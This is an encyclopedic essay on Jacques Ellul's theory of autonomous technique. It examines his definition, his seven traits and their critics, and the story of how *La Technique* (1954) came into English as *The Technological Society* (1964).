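# Jacques Ellul's Concept of Autonomous Technique

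## Ellul and the meaning of "technique" in 1954

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French historian of law, sociologist and lay theologian who spent most of his career at the University of Bordeaux. His best-known idea is *technique*, his word for the totality of methods that people have arrived at by reasoning and that aim at efficiency, in every field of human activity. It includes machines, but also accounting systems, advertising campaigns, army logistics and a swimmer's training schedule. In *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), Ellul argued that technique had become the main force shaping modern society and now develops by its own rules, regardless of political, economic or moral demands. An English edition, *The Technological Society*, followed in 1964. Readers have disagreed ever since about whether he was right and whether he thought anyone could do anything about it.

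### Ellul before the book

Ellul was born in Bordeaux in 1912 and grew up poor. His father lost his job in the crash of 1929. A year later Ellul, now a law student, borrowed Marx's *Capital* from the library and felt that he finally understood why, he recalled in *Perspectives on Our Age*, a 1979 book of interviews. In 1932 he converted to Christianity, and he joined the French Reformed Church without giving up Marx. The Vichy government, which collaborated with the German occupiers, dismissed him from his university post in 1940 because his father was foreign-born and because he had told students from Alsace not to trust Marshal Pétain, its head. He spent the rest of the war raising sheep and growing potatoes outside Bordeaux and carrying messages for the Resistance. After the Liberation he tried politics, but by 1947 he had left, convinced that politicians were powerless against their own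 administrations.

Ellul took the book's central question from Marx: what single factor does most to explain a society? Marx's answer for the nineteenth century was capital. Ellul asked what Marx would have chosen in the twentieth, and his friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geography teacher, had been answering "technique" since 1934. A comparison helped persuade Ellul. He thought a Soviet factory and an American factory were exactly the same, and if so, ownership cannot explain much about how a factory runs. Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, notes that Ellul specialised in the history of law and institutions and wrote his dissertation on the Roman father's right to sell his children. This training also prepared him to look for method in courts, ministries and armies as readily as in cotton mills.

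Ellul wrote the book between 1948 and 1950, but it was not published until 1954. The *enjeu* of its French title is the stake in a game or a bet, what the players stand to win or lose. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) translates the full title as "technique or the stake of the century". Willem Vanderburg, the engineer who interviewed Ellul in 1979, prefers "wager". "Stake" is closer, since an *enjeu* is the thing being bet and a wager is the act of betting. The English title lost this sense of something still undecided.

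### The definition

The usual definition of technique comes from a "Note to the Reader" in the English edition, where Ellul calls it "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency ...".

In Ellul's definition, "totality" means that technique is the whole body of methods taken together, so a single method, such as a way of laying bricks, is only *a* technique. "Rationally arrived at" excludes whatever people do from habit, custom or instinct, however well it works. "Absolute efficiency" looks odd next to the bracketed qualification, because something absolute should not depend on a stage of development. Ellul seems to mean that one method is better than all its rivals given the knowledge and equipment available at the time, and only until someone finds a better one. The last phrase, "in every field of human activity", extends the idea beyond the workshop to schools,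 hospitals, sport and politics.

Ellul explained that in French, *la technique* is the thing itself and *la technologie* is the study of it, just as sociology is the study of society. A car engine is an example of *technique*, while a course on engines belongs to *technologie*. English uses "technology" for both, and the word brings engineers and industry to mind. Vanderburg points out that people talk easily about techniques of public relations, while "technologies of public relations" is hardly English.

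### Why technique is neither the machine nor applied science

In Ellul's account, technique started with machines, and the machine still "represents the ideal toward which technique strives", in a phrase Matlack quotes. The machine fits this ideal because every part of it serves the result, and nothing in it depends on mood or local custom.

Nineteenth-century society did not suit the machine. Factories drew people into cities that had no decent place to put them, and the resulting slums, long hours and widespread misery called the whole social order into question. For Ellul, technique fitted society to the machine through measures that were not themselves machines. Builders put up housing around the factories, planners designed streets for heavy traffic, and governments wrote labour regulations and set up police forces.

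However, Elwell reports that Ellul also dated most organizational techniques to before the wide adoption of machinery, and considered them more important than mechanical inventions. In the interviews Ellul went further and treated the Industrial Revolution as one aspect of a larger change. The state, the law and the sciences all became more systematic in the same period, and he thought the contributors to Diderot's *Encyclopédie* were fully aware of it. This is compatible with the claim that the machine came first if it came first as a model, and only partly in time.

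He insisted just as firmly that technique is more than applied science. He argued that people had techniques long before they had science, and that tinkerers built the early machines by trial and error, not by applying scientists' discoveries as is commonly assumed. His standard example is the steam engine, which worked long before anyone could properly explain why. By the twentieth century, science also depended on technique, since scientists could not explore space, for example, without a mass of technical equipment. New techniques also come from combining old ones, without any new discovery, while some discoveries go unused for decades.

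This matters to the larger thesis because if technique were only science put to use, whatever guides scientists would guide technique as well. The historical evidence that technique precedes science is good for the period before the late nineteenth century, when Ellul himself thought the close link between science and invention began, but weaker afterwards. Nuclear power, for example, came out of physics laboratories and could not have been developed through practical tinkering alone. The two-way relation he described in 1979 is easier to defend than any claim that technique comes first.

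### From technical operation to technical phenomenon

Ellul's critics often pointed out that people have always used techniques. He agreed, and responded by distinguishing the *technical operation* from the *technical phenomenon*. A technical operation is any act done by a method to reach an end, such as splintering a flint or programming a computer. The technical phenomenon arises when people apply reason and consciousness to such operations and look everywhere for the one best means.

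Ellul uses a sword to illustrate the difference between a technical operation and the technical phenomenon. The smith who shaped a traditional African blade worked from practice and from what his predecessors had done, without calculating, and the blade was good. This was a technical operation. The anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan later tabulated the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows using modern knowledge of weapons. His figures might show that the smith's shape was excellent, but the smith had not used them. The technical phenomenon begins with the table of figures, because now someone can ask whether a different blade would do better.

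Reasoning about how to do a task first increases the number of methods, then reduces it to one. A person who reasons about a blade sees that its traditional form is only one among many, and begins to vary the curve, the weight and the metal. The same person then measures what each version achieves and, since efficiency is the test, keeps only the best. Consciousness, the other ingredient, explains why this approach spreads. Once people can see clearly what a calculated method gains, they try the same approach on matters they had left to chance or instinct.

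Athletics shows the whole sequence. A century before the interviews, Ellul said, each runner had a personal style and improved alone. Then coaches began to film every movement, look for slight delays or wasted gestures, and correct them. They also began to plan the athlete's food and sleep. Although no machine does the running, measured speed still determines which way of running survives.

Ellul used the same distinction to answer Emmanuel Mounier, the Catholic philosopher who led the personalist movement to which Ellul belonged in the 1930s. Mounier held that a flint arrowhead and an atomic bomb differ only in degree. Ellul replied with Marx's principle that a large enough change in quantity becomes a change in kind, and he cited the disagreement as one reason for their break. The principle alone settles little, because it does not specify how large the change must be. Ellul's better argument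 was historical. He claimed that people in earlier societies chose their methods for religious or traditional reasons and did not much mind if a more efficient one existed.

Elwell reports that Ellul based this partly on books on law, medicine and history from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, in which he found almost no logical order. A treatise on law might digress into alchemy. Ellul took this as a sign that the writers had no interest in finding the best method. Perhaps they had none, but how scholars organized their books is poor evidence of what shipwrights and millers were comparing at the time. Ellul also called the sixteenth century almost empty of technical development, yet he recorded advances in gun-making and agriculture. The contrast between old and new is better described as a difference in how often, and in how many fields, people reasoned about efficiency than as a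 clean break.

Ellul set aside mechanical technique because he thought it too familiar to need discussion, and he mentioned intellectual technique, such as libraries and card indexes, only in passing. He focused on three other fields. Economic technique ranges from the organization of labour to national planning. The technique of organization covers large firms, public administration, the courts and the army, where supply lines matter at least as much as weapons. Human technique includes medicine, genetics, teaching, advertising and propaganda, and here the human being "becomes the object of technique".

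### Five conditions in the nineteenth century

If reasoning about methods is so powerful, Ellul had to explain why it took hold only after centuries of slow progress. He credited five conditions that came together for the first time in western Europe. He thought that science came too late to be the cause and that the practical philosophy of the eighteenth century reached too few people.

The first was accumulated knowledge. Ellul emphasized technical experience, though Matlack calls it scientific knowledge. Over some 250 years, people had made many small practical improvements, none of them decisive, which later inventors could combine. The second was population growth, which increased the need for food, clothing and housing and also supplied workers and buyers. The third was an economy stable enough for people to invest in research and adaptable enough to absorb the results.

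Ellul gave most weight to the fourth condition, a society malleable enough to change. Until the eighteenth century, religious prohibitions, a fixed social hierarchy, guilds and extended families hindered new methods. Guilds kept their processes secret and forbade their members to use certain innovations. When these groups broke up, individuals lost the protection these groups gave and their reasons to refuse new methods. In England, landowners fenced off the common land that villagers depended on for their living, and many villagers with nowhere else to go moved to the cities, where factories found their workforce.

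The fifth condition was a clear intention to exploit technique, shared widely enough to direct the other four. Factory owners had this intention because efficient methods made money, and officials had it because such methods strengthened the state. Workers at first did not, and many were hostile. Elwell explains that Marx and other socialists helped change this by teaching workers to blame the owners rather than the methods. Shorter hours and cheaper goods later finished winning workers over.

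In 1979 Ellul gave the list with accumulated capital in place of the book's stable and adaptable economy, and he placed the turning point in the eighteenth century. The change makes little difference to his argument, though it brings him nearer to the ordinary economic history he was criticising. At the start, technique depended on circumstances it had not produced, such as a growing population and landowners' greed for pasture. Later, Ellul argued, it began to produce the circumstances it needed. Matlack gives the example of factory work exported to societies that were still firmly traditional, where it broke up local ties just as it had in Europe. So in Ellul's account, technique became independent at a certain date and had not always been so.

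### The objection that the definition takes in everything

Ellul's concept of technique covers blast furnaces, tax codes and swimming lessons. At a 1962 conference in California for which Ellul had written a paper, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, objected that the concept was too broad. The French sociologist Raymond Aron found Ellul's work too general and too systematic.

Ellul replied in the "Note to the Reader" that his definition was "not a theoretical construct". He wrote that he had examined one activity after another and recorded what people in each call technique, including the fields in which specialists say they have one. He told Aron that the theory is general because the phenomenon is. In his view, Aron had studied only one part of it, industry, while others had studied other parts, such as television or the large corporation.

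The first reply is stronger than it looks because it makes the definition a report on usage, which anyone can check. The definition also excludes some things, such as the smith's unreflecting craft and rituals that people keep up because their grandparents did. But usage can show only that propagandists, accountants and swimming coaches share a word, and probably a standard of success, not that their methods belong to one system with a common direction.

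An episode from Ellul's own life illustrates a further difficulty with the word "efficiency". When he campaigned against the development of the Aquitaine coast in the 1970s, he accused officials and investors of using the argument of technique to push through projects full of technical errors. Those projects were not efficient, so on a strict reading of the definition they were not technique, yet they are just the kind of thing he wrote the book to explain. The concept therefore has to be broader still, covering the pursuit and even the pretence of efficiency as well as its achievement. To show that so wide a range of activity forms a single thing, Ellul needed more than a definition, and he offered seven traits.

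## The seven traits and the argument that technique is autonomous

Ellul set out the seven traits in the second chapter of *The Technological Society*. He spent little time on rationality and artificiality, which he considered obvious. *Rationality* means that people bring calculation, standards and a division of labour to activities that used to be spontaneous. *Artificiality* means that technique replaces the natural world with a manufactured one, and Ellul expected that eventually no natural environment would remain. The other five are automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy. He returned to them in *The Technological System*, a sequel he published in French in 1977. Its English translator used "technology" for *technique*.

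### Automatism and the measure of efficiency

Ellul used "automatism" to mean that once people have measured what competing methods achieve, they have no real choice but to adopt the most efficient one. He compared this to arithmetic, where four is greater than three no matter who is counting. He also used the example of surgery, arguing that when surgeons learn to perform a previously impossible operation, it becomes part of what surgeons do. In his view, the person who appears to choose a method only records the results, which a machine could do equally well.

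People could still refuse the better method, but Ellul argues that they rarely do because of competition. An army, firm or political party that keeps its traditional methods loses to opponents who have dropped theirs. If it copies its opponents, it may win, but its traditional methods still disappear. This is the most persuasive part of his case, because he only has to assume that people want to avoid losing.

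Ellul admitted that capitalism often holds technical progress back. A company that has not yet paid off its old machines has a reason to keep better ones off the market, and patents help it do this. He took this point from the American economist Thorstein Veblen, and he agreed with Marx that technical progress would eventually crush capitalism, which has not happened. The admission is a difficulty for his claim that technique is autonomous, because if owners can shelve a more efficient machine to avoid losing money, profit sometimes decides which method people use.

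The comparison with 4 and 3 also works only if there is a single scale. In an invented case, a factory can choose between two methods. Method A makes 100 units an hour and injures eight workers a year, while method B makes 90 units an hour and injures two. Neither is best until someone weighs output against injury. Over a year of 2,000 working hours, A yields 20,000 more units and six more injuries, or about 3,300 extra units per extra injury. Two managers can both measure this correctly and still choose different methods, depending on whether they think preventing an injury matters more than making 3,300 units.

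Ellul could reply that safety is one more quantity to optimize. Insurers put a price on injuries, courts set damages, and engineers redesign the work until they find a method C that makes 100 units an hour with only two injuries. Nobody who cares about output and safety has any reason to prefer A or B to C, so automatism holds. Until someone finds C, however, the factory needs an exchange rate between units and injuries, which it can't get by measuring the two methods. A legislature, a court, a union or an owner sets that rate, and two countries with different compensation laws can have different "best" methods for the same product. Automatism describes fairly well what happens once people have settled what to count and at what rate, but Ellul did not show that they settle those questions automatically.

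### Self-augmentation and its two laws

Ellul argued that technique now grows with less and less decisive human intervention. Thousands of people in every trade routinely make small improvements, which add up without anyone planning the overall result. He pointed to inventions that appear in several countries at about the same time, which suggests that the stock of existing methods matters more than the individual inventor. Techniques also create problems that only further techniques seem able to solve. Elwell's *Technique and Control* gives the example of the car, which brought congestion, accidents and sprawling suburbs, and with them more road-building and more congestion.

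In the sequel Ellul added the French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel's observation that the crafts that progressed least were those that could have most improved the majority's material conditions. Ellul concluded that human need had never directed innovation. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that poor people, unlike governments buying rockets, could not pay for inventions.

He summed up self-augmentation in two laws:

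1. Within a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible.
2. Technical progress tends to grow geometrically, not arithmetically.

Ellul's first law, that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, rests on the way techniques depend on one another. For example, a city that has spread out because its residents drive cannot easily give up driving. Ellul allowed that when a civilization collapses, its successors may lose some of its methods.

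His reason for the second law was that existing techniques combine to produce new ones, so a larger stock offers more combinations. Whether this gives geometric growth, meaning growth by a constant factor at each step, depends on which combinations count. If new techniques come from pairs of old ones, 10 techniques make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. This growth is fast but not geometric, because the eleventh technique raises the number of pairs by 22 per cent and the twenty-first by only about 11 per cent. If a combination may include any number of techniques, the number of possible subsets doubles with each addition, from 1,024 for 10 techniques to 2,048 for 11 and more than a million for 20.

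Most possible combinations of techniques would be useless, however, and someone has to try the promising ones. Ellul described innovation as trial and error, with thousands of failures for each lasting success. His figures for American spending on research and development rise steeply, from $300 million in 1946 to $25 billion in 1971, but he noted that the return in economic productivity had become tiny. The second law is easier to defend as a claim that technical change speeds up as techniques accumulate than as a claim about the mathematical form of that change.

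Ellul held that progress has no limit for techniques taken as a whole, but he did not claim this for any particular technique. The end of supersonic passenger flights in 2003, for example, does not contradict him. In *The Technological System*, he applied the same reasoning to the budget cuts in space and nuclear research around 1970. He wrote that when growth stops in one field, it resumes in another after a delay. But he did not specify how long the delay might last, so it is hard to think of a slowdown that would count against his claim.

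### Monism and the atomic bomb

Monism is the claim that all techniques form one whole, so a society cannot keep the good uses and drop the bad ones. Some of the evidence comes from industrial history. James Watt's steam engine needed a tight fit between piston and cylinder, which John Wilkinson's boring machine made possible. Other links are between machines and management. American planners devised a scheduling method called PERT to build Polaris missiles, and managers then adopted it for complex projects of every kind.

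Ellul's best-known conclusion about ethics, which he drew from this unity, is that a technique cannot be separated from its use. He argued that a technique is already a way of using things, with rules that determine how to do it properly. A person can follow the rules or leave the technique alone, but there is no separate "use" for morality to correct. Ellul therefore rejected the common argument that technique is good or neutral in itself and only its use is bad.

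He also argued that the harmful effects come with the method, whoever owns it. If a new machine puts several hundred factory workers out of a job, a capitalist expects them to find other work eventually, so they lose their income for a time. A socialist planner sends them to another region, so they lose their home and neighbours. He predicted that police forces would end up monitoring everyone, even without a dictator who wanted this, because files, telephone taps and crowd control work better the more people they cover. Elwell thinks that phone tracking and facial recognition have proved him right.

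The hardest case is the atomic bomb. Many people wished that scientists had gone straight to peaceful atomic energy. Ellul replied that this was impossible, because an explosion was technically simpler than an industrial power plant and research had to pass through the simpler stage first. He also argued that a state that had the bomb would use it, because people use whatever technique makes available without distinguishing good from evil. He quoted Jacques Soustelle, a French politician who had recently been the minister responsible for atomic energy, who said of the bomb in May 1960: "Since it was possible, it was necessary." Ellul considered this remark a formula for the whole of technical evolution, and readers often mistakenly credit it to him.

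The history does not fit this claim very well. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, two and a half years before the first atomic explosion, and reactors then produced the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Electricity from reactors did come later, but wartime governments had set the priorities. Canada, Japan and Sweden have since run nuclear power stations without building bombs, so a country can adopt one use without the other. A weaker form of monism survives, since the plants that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for weapons, and international inspectors therefore have to monitor them.

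### Universalism

Ellul described technique as spreading both across countries and across areas of life. He attributed the geographical spread to trade, war, the similar training that technicians receive everywhere, and rapid communications, which require similar equipment at both ends. As an example of the spread across areas of life, he cited a February 1975 broadcast by the director of the French standards association. Standardization had begun in 1918 to make wartime production efficient. The director wanted to extend it to language and intellectual exchange, and declared that "we have to standardize everything in order to universalize everything". The broadcast is good evidence that he had this ambition, but not that it succeeded.

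Few people would dispute that modern methods have spread around the world. Ellul also claimed that they have the same causes and effects under every political regime, and that local differences are secondary. He relied heavily on the likeness between American and Soviet industry, but some of that likeness came from deliberate copying. In 1929 the Soviet government signed a contract with Ford for help in building a car factory at Nizhny Novgorod. The officials who signed it may have felt that they had to catch up or be defeated, which would support Ellul's point about competition. But a government still made the decision, and that decision explains the resemblance without any separate law of technique.

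### Autonomy

Ellul builds on the previous four traits to argue that technique is autonomous, "a reality in itself", in a phrase that Matlack quotes. He never claimed that it escapes physical or biological laws. He took an example from the architectural historian Sigfried Giedion's work on the mechanization of baking. Because dough is a living material, the mechanized bakery needed more separate stages and more precautions than the old one. Manufacturers succeeded only after they had altered the bread to suit the machines and the public had acquired a taste for it.

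Ellul argued that money can help or obstruct technical progress but never determines its direction. He thought that industry and the military adopted automation because it had become technically possible, and that the economic and political reasons came afterwards. The French economist Benjamin Coriat argued instead, in 1976, that owners adopt only those techniques that raise profits or tighten their control over workers. Ellul answered that if this were so, workers would be more dominated than they had been a century earlier and capitalism would be more secure, and he believed that neither was true. This answer is weaker than he supposed, because owners may choose a machine for profit and then get effects they did not want.

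Ellul conceded that governments intervene constantly, but he found that technicians prepare their decisions. He also found that states almost always choose whatever increases their power, and that ideology counts for little by comparison. In 1968, for example, Peru asked the Soviet Union about the Peruvian copper deposits at Cuajone, and the Soviet experts recommended the Americans, who alone had the technology to mine them properly.

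Ellul wrote that when politicians overrule technical considerations, the result is generally disastrous. His examples include the choice of oil over coal for heating and of oil over dams for electricity. These examples undermine his argument, because if governments chose oil for political reasons, then political decisions determined how millions of people heated their homes. He also accepted that political leaders at war choose among techniques that they cannot all use at once, which is hard to reconcile with automatism.

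Morality was the outside authority that concerned Ellul most. "Technique tolerates no judgment from without and accepts no limitation," he wrote in *The Technological Society*. In the sequel he attributed this largely to the people involved. Researchers claim the freedom to investigate anything, technicians claim the same freedom to apply the results, and both regard ethics as a private matter. In a 1961 survey of students at France's elite scientific schools, almost all denied that philosophy had any value, though they thought good French was useful for writing reports. Ellul added that technique then produces its own morality, in which precision, hard work and a realistic attitude are virtues.

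However, Ellul mentioned cases in which outside standards constrained technicians. French courts refused to allow some medical experiments even when the subject consented, and doctors complained that the law was impeding progress. In 1974 a group around the biologist Paul Berg called for a halt to certain genetic experiments, and researchers observed it until the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on precautions. The work then continued under rules it would not otherwise have had, although Ellul could say that the halt was short and did not end the research.

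The individual has a small part in technical processes. Ellul compared a person in such a process to a token that starts a slot machine but takes no part in its operation. Specialization makes this worse by dividing responsibility. The engineers who develop atomic power leave the dangers of plutonium to somebody else, and each person can say that he did not cause the overall result.

### Three readings of autonomy

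Readers have understood "autonomous" in at least three ways. One, which Ellul rejected outright, is that technique has a will. Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar of literature, complained at the 1962 conference in California that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster", and Ellul did write of technique as an organism that tolerates some things and demands others. Matlack compares him with Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, who in 2010 likened technology to a complex organism that often follows "its own urges". But in *The Technological System* Ellul denied that he was describing some all-powerful being with intentions, and compared technique to a market. A market arises unplanned from many people buying and selling for their own reasons, yet it has laws that no buyer or seller can change.

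The market comparison supports a different reading, that no one directs technique as a whole. Of the three readings, this one has the most support, both in Ellul's text and in the evidence. It follows from the countless small improvements, competitive pressure and divided responsibility, and it requires nothing mysterious. But it proves less than Ellul wanted, because no one directs a market as a whole either, yet governments tax, regulate and sometimes close markets.

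Ellul therefore needed the further claim that outside standards no longer constrain technique, and he made it in a qualified form. Some critics had argued that autonomy must be absolute or not exist. He replied that a sovereign state is not a colony, even though its neighbours limit what it can do. Similarly, he wrote, political decisions and economic crises can divert technical progress or even halt it for a time. But he insisted that these influences are always secondary, and that a government which defies a technical imperative will eventually ruin itself.

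Space research shows how difficult this is to test. In October 1963 Leonid Sedov, who chaired the Soviet commission on interplanetary research, declared that no force could stop such research, and Ellul thought the remark applied to all technology. Elwell has noticed technicians repeatedly saying the same about general artificial intelligence. Such statements show what technicians believe, or would like others to believe. Ellul's own book records that the American government abruptly cut back NASA's programme in February 1970. He could answer that the engineers and the money moved to other fields, and that technique as a whole kept growing. That may be true, but he would be conceding that a government can stop a particular project for its own reasons, and people who oppose a dam or a weapon are usually arguing about a particular project. Ellul also set no date by which a disobedient government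 must come to ruin.

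## How the book reached English readers, 1961 to 1964

Ellul needed four years to find a publisher for *La Technique*. Teusch's *Wer war Jacques Ellul?* (2021) reports that several refused it before Ellul's friend Maurice Duverger, an influential political scientist, interested the Paris firm Armand Colin. The book drew little notice when it came out in 1954. In Jerónimo, Garcia and Mitcham's collection *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century* (2013), the American philosopher Carl Mitcham counts ten reviews, most in periodicals linked to French Protestant intellectual life and only one from outside France. Duverger reviewed it in *Le Monde*. By 1964 the French edition was out of print.

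The book found a few serious readers abroad. In the early 1960s the German sociologist Helmut Schelsky used it to build a model of the "technical state", which started a debate about technocracy that lasted several years. English readers knew Ellul only as a theologian. Two of his religious books had appeared in translation, in 1951 and 1960, and in 23 reviews nobody mentioned that he was a historian and sociologist by profession.

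### What Aldous Huxley did

The usual account of how the book came into English is Alfred A. Knopf's "Statement from the Publisher", at the front of the paperback. It begins at the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research institute in Santa Barbara, California, founded by Robert Hutchins. In 1961 Hutchins and his colleague Scott Buchanan asked the novelist Aldous Huxley about European works on technology, and Huxley recommended Ellul's above all. W. H. Ferry, also of the Center, told Knopf about the book. Knopf could not read Ellul's French, so he relied on Buchanan and on Robert K. Merton, a leading American sociologist. John Wilkinson of the Center translated the book, and the Center helped with the costs.

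In Wilkinson's account, which Mitcham summarizes, events began earlier, in 1959, when Huxley prompted him and some colleagues to start a reading group on *La Technique*. Wilkinson was then teaching philosophy at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Hutchins asked Huxley for a suitable book at about the same time, and Wilkinson joined the Center's staff in 1962. The two accounts differ by about two years on when Hutchins asked, but they are otherwise compatible, since Huxley could easily have recommended the book to both Wilkinson and Hutchins, who headed an institute in the same town.

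A letter supports Wilkinson's date for the reading group. On 5 January 1959 Huxley, who had come to the University of California to lecture, wrote to his brother Julian that he was reading *La Technique*. Teusch gives the letter in German translation. Huxley called the book the best he had read on the subject, though he found the style rather obscure. He was depressed by its argument for autonomy, in which technique develops in every field by the laws of its own nature and not those of human nature. He urged Julian to read it, and thought that Ellul covered the ground more thoroughly than Lewis Mumford, the American historian of technology. Huxley was therefore recommending the book two years before the conversation Knopf describes.

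A more famous remark has weaker support. In its introduction to Gill's interview *Jacques Ellul* (1984), *Christianity Today* reported, without giving a source, that Huxley said Ellul had "made the case" he himself had tried to make in *Brave New World* (1932), a novel about a society kept docile by drugs and conditioning. Huxley may have said it, and Duverger had already connected the two writers in his 1954 review. Both men worried about people who are kept content. In Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964), a tired worker finds at the cinema a freedom that he lacks at work and at home.

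Huxley and Ellul disagreed about who controls technique. In *The Ultimate Revolution*, a talk at Berkeley in March 1962, Huxley (1962) warned of techniques that would let a "controlling oligarchy" make people love their servitude. If *Brave New World* makes an argument, it is also mostly about rulers with very good tools. Ellul thought that nobody controlled technique as a whole.

Huxley recommended the book to his brother, to Wilkinson and to the Center. He did not translate it, write its introduction or decide to publish it, and he died in November 1963, before it came out. Teusch credits him with successfully pressing the Center for an American edition, which is more than Knopf's statement supports. Ferry seems to have done more of the practical work. According to *Ellul and Merton*, he "shepherded" the translation and was so eager to share it that he sent an unpublished manuscript to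 Thomas Merton, a Trappist monk and writer unrelated to the sociologist.

Later retellings tend to leave out these other people. At a 1993 gathering in Ellul's honour, Ivan Illich, the Austrian-born critic of modern schools and medicine, recalled that Wilkinson had handed him a copy at the Center in 1965, having translated it on Huxley's strong recommendation. *Technique, Perception, and Friendship* quotes the speech. Illich's account is accurate but omits Ferry, Buchanan, Robert K. Merton and the man who paid the printer.

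### The Santa Barbara conference of March 1962

Ellul's argument was available to English readers two years before the book was. In March 1962 the editors of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* sponsored a week-long conference at the Center for about two dozen experts. The host of the Berkeley talk described the conference's subject as the control of human behaviour, but Huxley corrected him, saying that the participants had discussed technology in general, its likely effects on society, and the problems of transplanting it to underdeveloped countries.

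Wilkinson and Huxley both attended the conference. Ellul did not, but he sent a long essay that summarized *La Technique* and extended its argument. The journal *Technology and Culture* opened a special issue with the essay later that year, and the proceedings became a book in 1963. The editor of the papers wrote in the issue's introduction that people must put technology under the control of reason, but Ellul argued in his essay that it was too late to do so.

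The responses were milder than the quotations from them suggest. Although Walter Ong talked of Frankenstein's monster, he agreed with much of the essay, and Gerard Piel objected to little besides the breadth of the concept. The sharpest reply came from Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish pioneer of radar. In a passage that Matlack quotes, he attributed Ellul's pessimism to having been "brought up mainly on a diet of printed paper", whereas he had grown up on wood shavings and metal filings.

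This is a good joke, and it is partly fair, because Ellul wrote about factories from what he had read. It is less fair to the rest of his case, because anyone who wants to know how courts, tax offices and army supply lines work has to read a lot of documents. The conference brought Ellul more publicity than support. According to Mitcham, most participants neither endorsed nor opposed his analysis, and simply argued that scholars should pay more attention to technology as a social phenomenon.

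### What changed between 1954 and 1964

Knopf was apparently preparing the book by the time of the conference, since the Library of Congress number on its copyright page begins with 62, the year the library would have assigned it. Knopf called the result a "revised American edition". Mitcham explains that the Center's interest led Ellul to make a modest revision, and that the revised text did not appear in French until 1990. His comparison of the three editions shows where the main additions went. *Technique and Control* describes the Knopf book as a translation of a later edition, which could wrongly suggest that a newer French edition had already been published.

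| Text | French, 1954 | English, 1964 | French, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Look at the Future" | No | Yes, as chapter 6 | Yes, as a "Postface" |
| "Note to the Reader", with the definition of technique | No | Yes, dated June 1963 | No |
| Ellul's foreword to the American edition | No | Yes | No |
| Appendix on the ambivalence of technical progress | No | No, but printed with the 1962 conference essay | Yes |

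The English edition also gained an index and an introduction by Robert K. Merton. In his new foreword Ellul answered the charge of pessimism.

The additions matter because people often quote the English book as evidence of what Ellul thought in 1954. The last chapter contains one of his bleakest sentences about the technical world: "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." If that chapter was new, the sentence dates from the early 1960s. At least part of the chapter must have been written after 1954, because it discusses a series that the Paris weekly *L'Express* published in 1960, in which American and Soviet scientists predicted life in the year 2000. They expected routine voyages to the moon, wholly synthetic food, a ban on natural reproduction and "electronic banks" that would send knowledge directly into the nervous system.

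Ellul also made changes earlier in the book. The second chapter's discussion of monism includes a remark by Jacques Soustelle about the atomic bomb that dates from May 1960. A reader who needs to know what Ellul held in 1954 therefore has to check the 1954 French text, because the 1990 edition includes the later chapter. The central thesis, however, was already in the 1954 edition. Jerónimo and colleagues quote a sentence from page 12 in which Ellul wrote that technique "has become autonomous, creating its own devouring world".

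Ellul's definition of technique appears in the "Note to the Reader", which has no French original to check it against. Mitcham suspects that "having" in "having absolute efficiency" is slightly misleading and suggests "aiming at" instead, based on how Ellul discusses efficiency elsewhere. With that change, the definition would cover the badly planned projects on the Aquitaine coast, which the English wording leaves out. Mitcham's wording fits Ellul's practice better, but it is a conjecture.

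Two choices of wording also affected how English readers understood the argument. The publisher changed the title because, as *Technique and Control* explains, the word *technique* does not translate well into English. Matlack objects that *The Technological Society* leads readers to expect a book about technology and its place in society, when Ellul's subject was much broader. Wilkinson kept "technique" as the main term in the text, but the last chapter also uses the phrases "the shell of technology" and "the aims of technology", so a careful reader has to work out whether the two words mean the same thing.

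Wilkinson's other choice was "monism", his translation of Ellul's *insécabilité*, which means that something cannot be cut up. He commented on the translation in a footnote. In English, monism is a philosophical term for the doctrine that reality is ultimately one. But something can be one and still be divisible, like a loaf of bread. Ellul's argument about good and bad uses depends on technique being impossible to divide, which the French word expresses directly. Mitcham's gloss, "indivisibility", is closer to the French.

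### Why the book found more readers in the United States

The book succeeded slowly in America. It sold almost 3,000 copies in its first year, according to a Knopf note cited by Mitcham, although Teusch says it quickly became an academic bestseller. It received about a dozen reviews in its first two or three years, hardly more than the ten for *La Technique*. By 1967, however, it was in paperback and other publications had reprinted at least six selections from it. It was still in print nearly fifty years after publication.

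Ellul said the book found American readers because it described what they were already experiencing. Mitcham thinks this cannot be enough, because many other books did the same. He thinks the revival of environmentalism after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), a book about pesticides, may have helped, but it led Americans to read Ellul as a defender of nature against technology, which was not quite his position. Mitcham's main explanation is that the book had two groups of organized supporters in the United States and nothing comparable in France.

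Nearly every issue of the Center's newsletter, which ran from 1963 to 1967, mentioned Ellul or technology. The magazine that replaced it kept up this coverage into the early 1970s and reached a circulation of more than 50,000, so it could bring such ideas to far more people than had bought the book in its first year. The Center also held a second symposium in 1965 and introduced visiting writers, including Illich, to Ellul's work.

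The other was a Protestant left that had grown out of the civil rights movement and already knew Ellul's theology. Jim Holloway, who taught philosophy and religion at Berea College in Kentucky, edited *Katallagete*, the magazine of the Committee of Southern Churchmen. He thought that racism and technology took possession of people in the same way, and that only religious reconciliation could free them. In 1970 the magazine published a special issue on Ellul, which became the first book about his work.

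The Vietnam War brought Ellul readers who did not share this faith. Langdon Winner, a political theorist who read Ellul as a graduate student, told Mitcham that worries about militarism, consumerism and pollution "found a powerful focusing lens in Ellul's writing". Someone asked Wilkinson what he had been thinking when he made a French right-winger the darling of the American left. Teusch considers the question only half justified. Ellul did become popular with the student protesters, but he was closer to libertarian socialism than to the right.

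Thomas Merton belonged to both audiences. In a letter to a French Franciscan, printed in *Witness to Freedom* (1994), he called Ellul's argument "entirely convincing" and mentioned how much discussion the book had caused. While reading it, he noted that the peace movement's attitude to technology would determine its spiritual basis. *Ellul and Merton* traces Ellul's influence on a retreat that Merton led for peace activists in November 1964.

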